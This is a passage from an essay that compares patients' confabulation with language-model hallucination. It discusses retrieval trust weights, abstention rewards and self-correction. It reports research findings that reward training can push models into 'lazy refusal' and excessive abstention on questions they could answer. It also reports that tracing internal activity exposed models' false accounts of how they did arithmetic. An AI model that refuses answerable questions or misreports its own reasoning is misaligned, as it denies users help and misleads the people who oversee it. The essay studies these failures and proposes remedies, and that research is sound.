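The closest thing to a diary for a model is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages in the context window. Engineers developed it to supply facts that a model lacks or has wrong, and they didn't need neuropsychology to think of it. Part of the clinical experience with diaries also doesn't apply to models, because a patient has to remember that the diary exists, while software can add the text to the context window every time.

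The question of trust does apply to models. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites findings from 2024 that even leading models often ignored a retrieved passage that contradicted what they had learned, and that irrelevant documents could make answers worse. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes models as inconsistent in which source they follow. Models can also distort the right passage or generalise too far from it, both of which *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lists among the common failures.

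*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses this as an "implicit trust weight", λ. Each possible answer y gets one score from the model without the documents and another with them, and the model gives the answer with the highest weighted total:

total(y) = λ × score without documents + (1 − λ) × score with documents

Suppose a company has changed its chief executive. Without documents, the model gives the former chief executive a score of 6 and the new one a score of 2. With a recent news report in the context window, the scores are 3 and 5. If λ is 0.5, the former chief executive scores higher, 4.5 to 3.5, even though the report names the successor. If λ is 0.2, the successor scores higher, 4.4 to 3.6. The weight λ describes the model's behaviour, and we should not expect to find a component inside the model that sets it. The paper suggests that λ depends partly on how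 familiar the subject is, so documents may influence models least when they concern the people and companies that appear most often in the training data.

Lowering λ everywhere would be a mistake, because documents can be wrong or irrelevant. In an example from *PAIRS* (2025), a model could correctly compare people's birth dates from memory, but incomplete search results could mislead it. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) adds that suppressing a model's stored knowledge often makes it more likely to misread the text. The approach in *ERA* (2026) is more promising. It estimates separately how well the stored knowledge and the documents support an answer, and uses any disagreement between them to train the model when to abstain.

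Researchers can test whether a model failed to consult a document or consulted it but didn't rely on it. They could ask the model to quote the sentence that answers a question, then ask the question in a fresh copy of the conversation. A model that quotes the successor's name but still answers with the predecessor's has the information and isn't using it. More or better documents are unlikely to help such a model. This may partly explain why, in the tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that used outside knowledge corrected so few of the confabulations they detected.

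### Rewarding "I don't know"

Abstention training tries to make models follow the advice the Granada therapists gave patients, that no answer is better than a guess. In its simplest form, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The idea follows from Kalai and colleagues' analysis of scoring, but the trial gives it little support, because treated patients gave about as many answers as before. They got many more of them right, which was possible because they had seen the material minutes earlier. A model that never learned a stranger's birthday can't improve that way, so abstaining is the best it can do without looking the date up.

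The training can work. *TIAR* (2026) reports second-hand that three-way rewards of this kind reduced hallucinations by 19.1 per cent in a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could cut wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

Training with rewards can also go wrong, as *KARL* (2026) found. Rewarding only right answers made models more accurate, but they stopped abstaining and fabricated a great deal. Fixed rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions could instead make models abstain too much. In this training, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. Early on, most attempts at a hard question are wrong, so abstaining gets a higher reward on average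 and the model does it more. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are 0 and none is above average, so the model has nothing to learn from and may keep abstaining on questions it could have answered.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes how models that search for information similarly drift towards "lazy refusal", because refusing is much easier than a search with several steps. Its remedy varies the reward for refusing according to how likely the model was to answer that question correctly, and reduces the reward when refusals become too common.

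Errorless learning would be a particularly bad guide for reward-based training of models. It keeps patients from guessing wrong because they may remember the wrong guess and forget the correction. Reward-based training needs the model to make both right and wrong guesses, and it stops working when every attempt earns the same reward.

### A check before the answer

On the strategic retrieval account, confabulating patients have lost, or don't use, the check that people normally make on a memory before saying it. Therapists can only try to get the patient to use that check again, or wait for it to recover. They can't read a patient's feeling of rightness from outside and overrule it.

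Developers have more choice. They can add a program that reads the model's internal activity, as Nguyen's team did with a classifier that was better than the models themselves at choosing whether to answer or abstain. They can compare several answers, have a second model check the facts, or replace a poor checker without changing the model that answers. Trying to find and repair a model's damaged check could waste a lot of effort if a separate one works better.

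The Granada team's idea that patients leave a false memory unchecked when it has no rival suggests a specific experiment. Researchers could supply the rival by having a model produce its best alternative answer and then choose between the two. In the control condition, the model would reconsider its single answer at the same length. If the clinical idea applies, a rival should help most when the model has learned the right answer but doesn't usually give it, and hardly at all when it never learned the fact. *PAIRS* already has a model answer a question in two ways before deciding whether to search, so engineers are close to this idea without the clinical theory.

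### Asking the model to look again

The simplest remedy is to ask the model whether it is sure. In this approach, called intrinsic self-correction, a model criticises and revises its own answer without new information. Clinical experience gives reason to doubt that this works. When questioned about her story, A.R. added to it. One patient in Brooks's review did learn to recognise his errors by listening to recordings of himself, but his therapist also checked his statements against photographs and letters, and the therapy took two years.

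Models do better than that comparison suggests, at least on some tasks. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics problems and questions about cause and effect. When Llama 3.1 8B reviewed its answers to the mathematics problems, its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, though it also changed 19.1 per cent of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

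Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how good the model was to begin with. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

A model that started with 40 of 100 answers right and had Llama's h of 0.191 would change about 8 of them to wrong answers, so it would have to correct about 33 of the other 60 for a net gain of 25 right answers. A model with the same h that started with 90 right would change about 17 to wrong answers, and would end up worse off even if it corrected all 10 of the answers it originally got wrong.

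*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. Mathematics is probably one of the more favorable tasks, because a model can check a sum using only the numbers in the question, whereas checking whether *Varghese* is a real case requires information the question doesn't contain. Zhang also tested asking for a revision only when signals from the first answer suggest it is needed. This helped in some settings, but a simpler fixed rule worked better in others.

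The table matches each clinical account with the remedy it would suggest.

| Clinical account | Suggested remedy | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Reward admissions of ignorance | Can reduce false answers, but fixed rewards can teach a model to refuse too much, as *KARL* found |
| Confusion about time | Supply the date and current documents | Gemini 3 accepted the date after a web search, but models sometimes prefer what they learned in training |
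| Strategic retrieval | Search again, and check before answering | Written reasoning improves recall, and outside classifiers choose better than the model when to abstain |
| Source monitoring | Label where each statement came from | Researchers can switch a model between stored and supplied facts, but whether labels reduce fabrication is an open question |
| Invented explanations | Compare the explanation with an independent record | Tracing internal activity has exposed false accounts of arithmetic, but only in selected cases |
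| Intact but unused checks | Show errors with proof, or supply a rival answer | Review without new evidence both repairs and spoils answers, as Zhang found, and the rival-answer experiment remains to be done |
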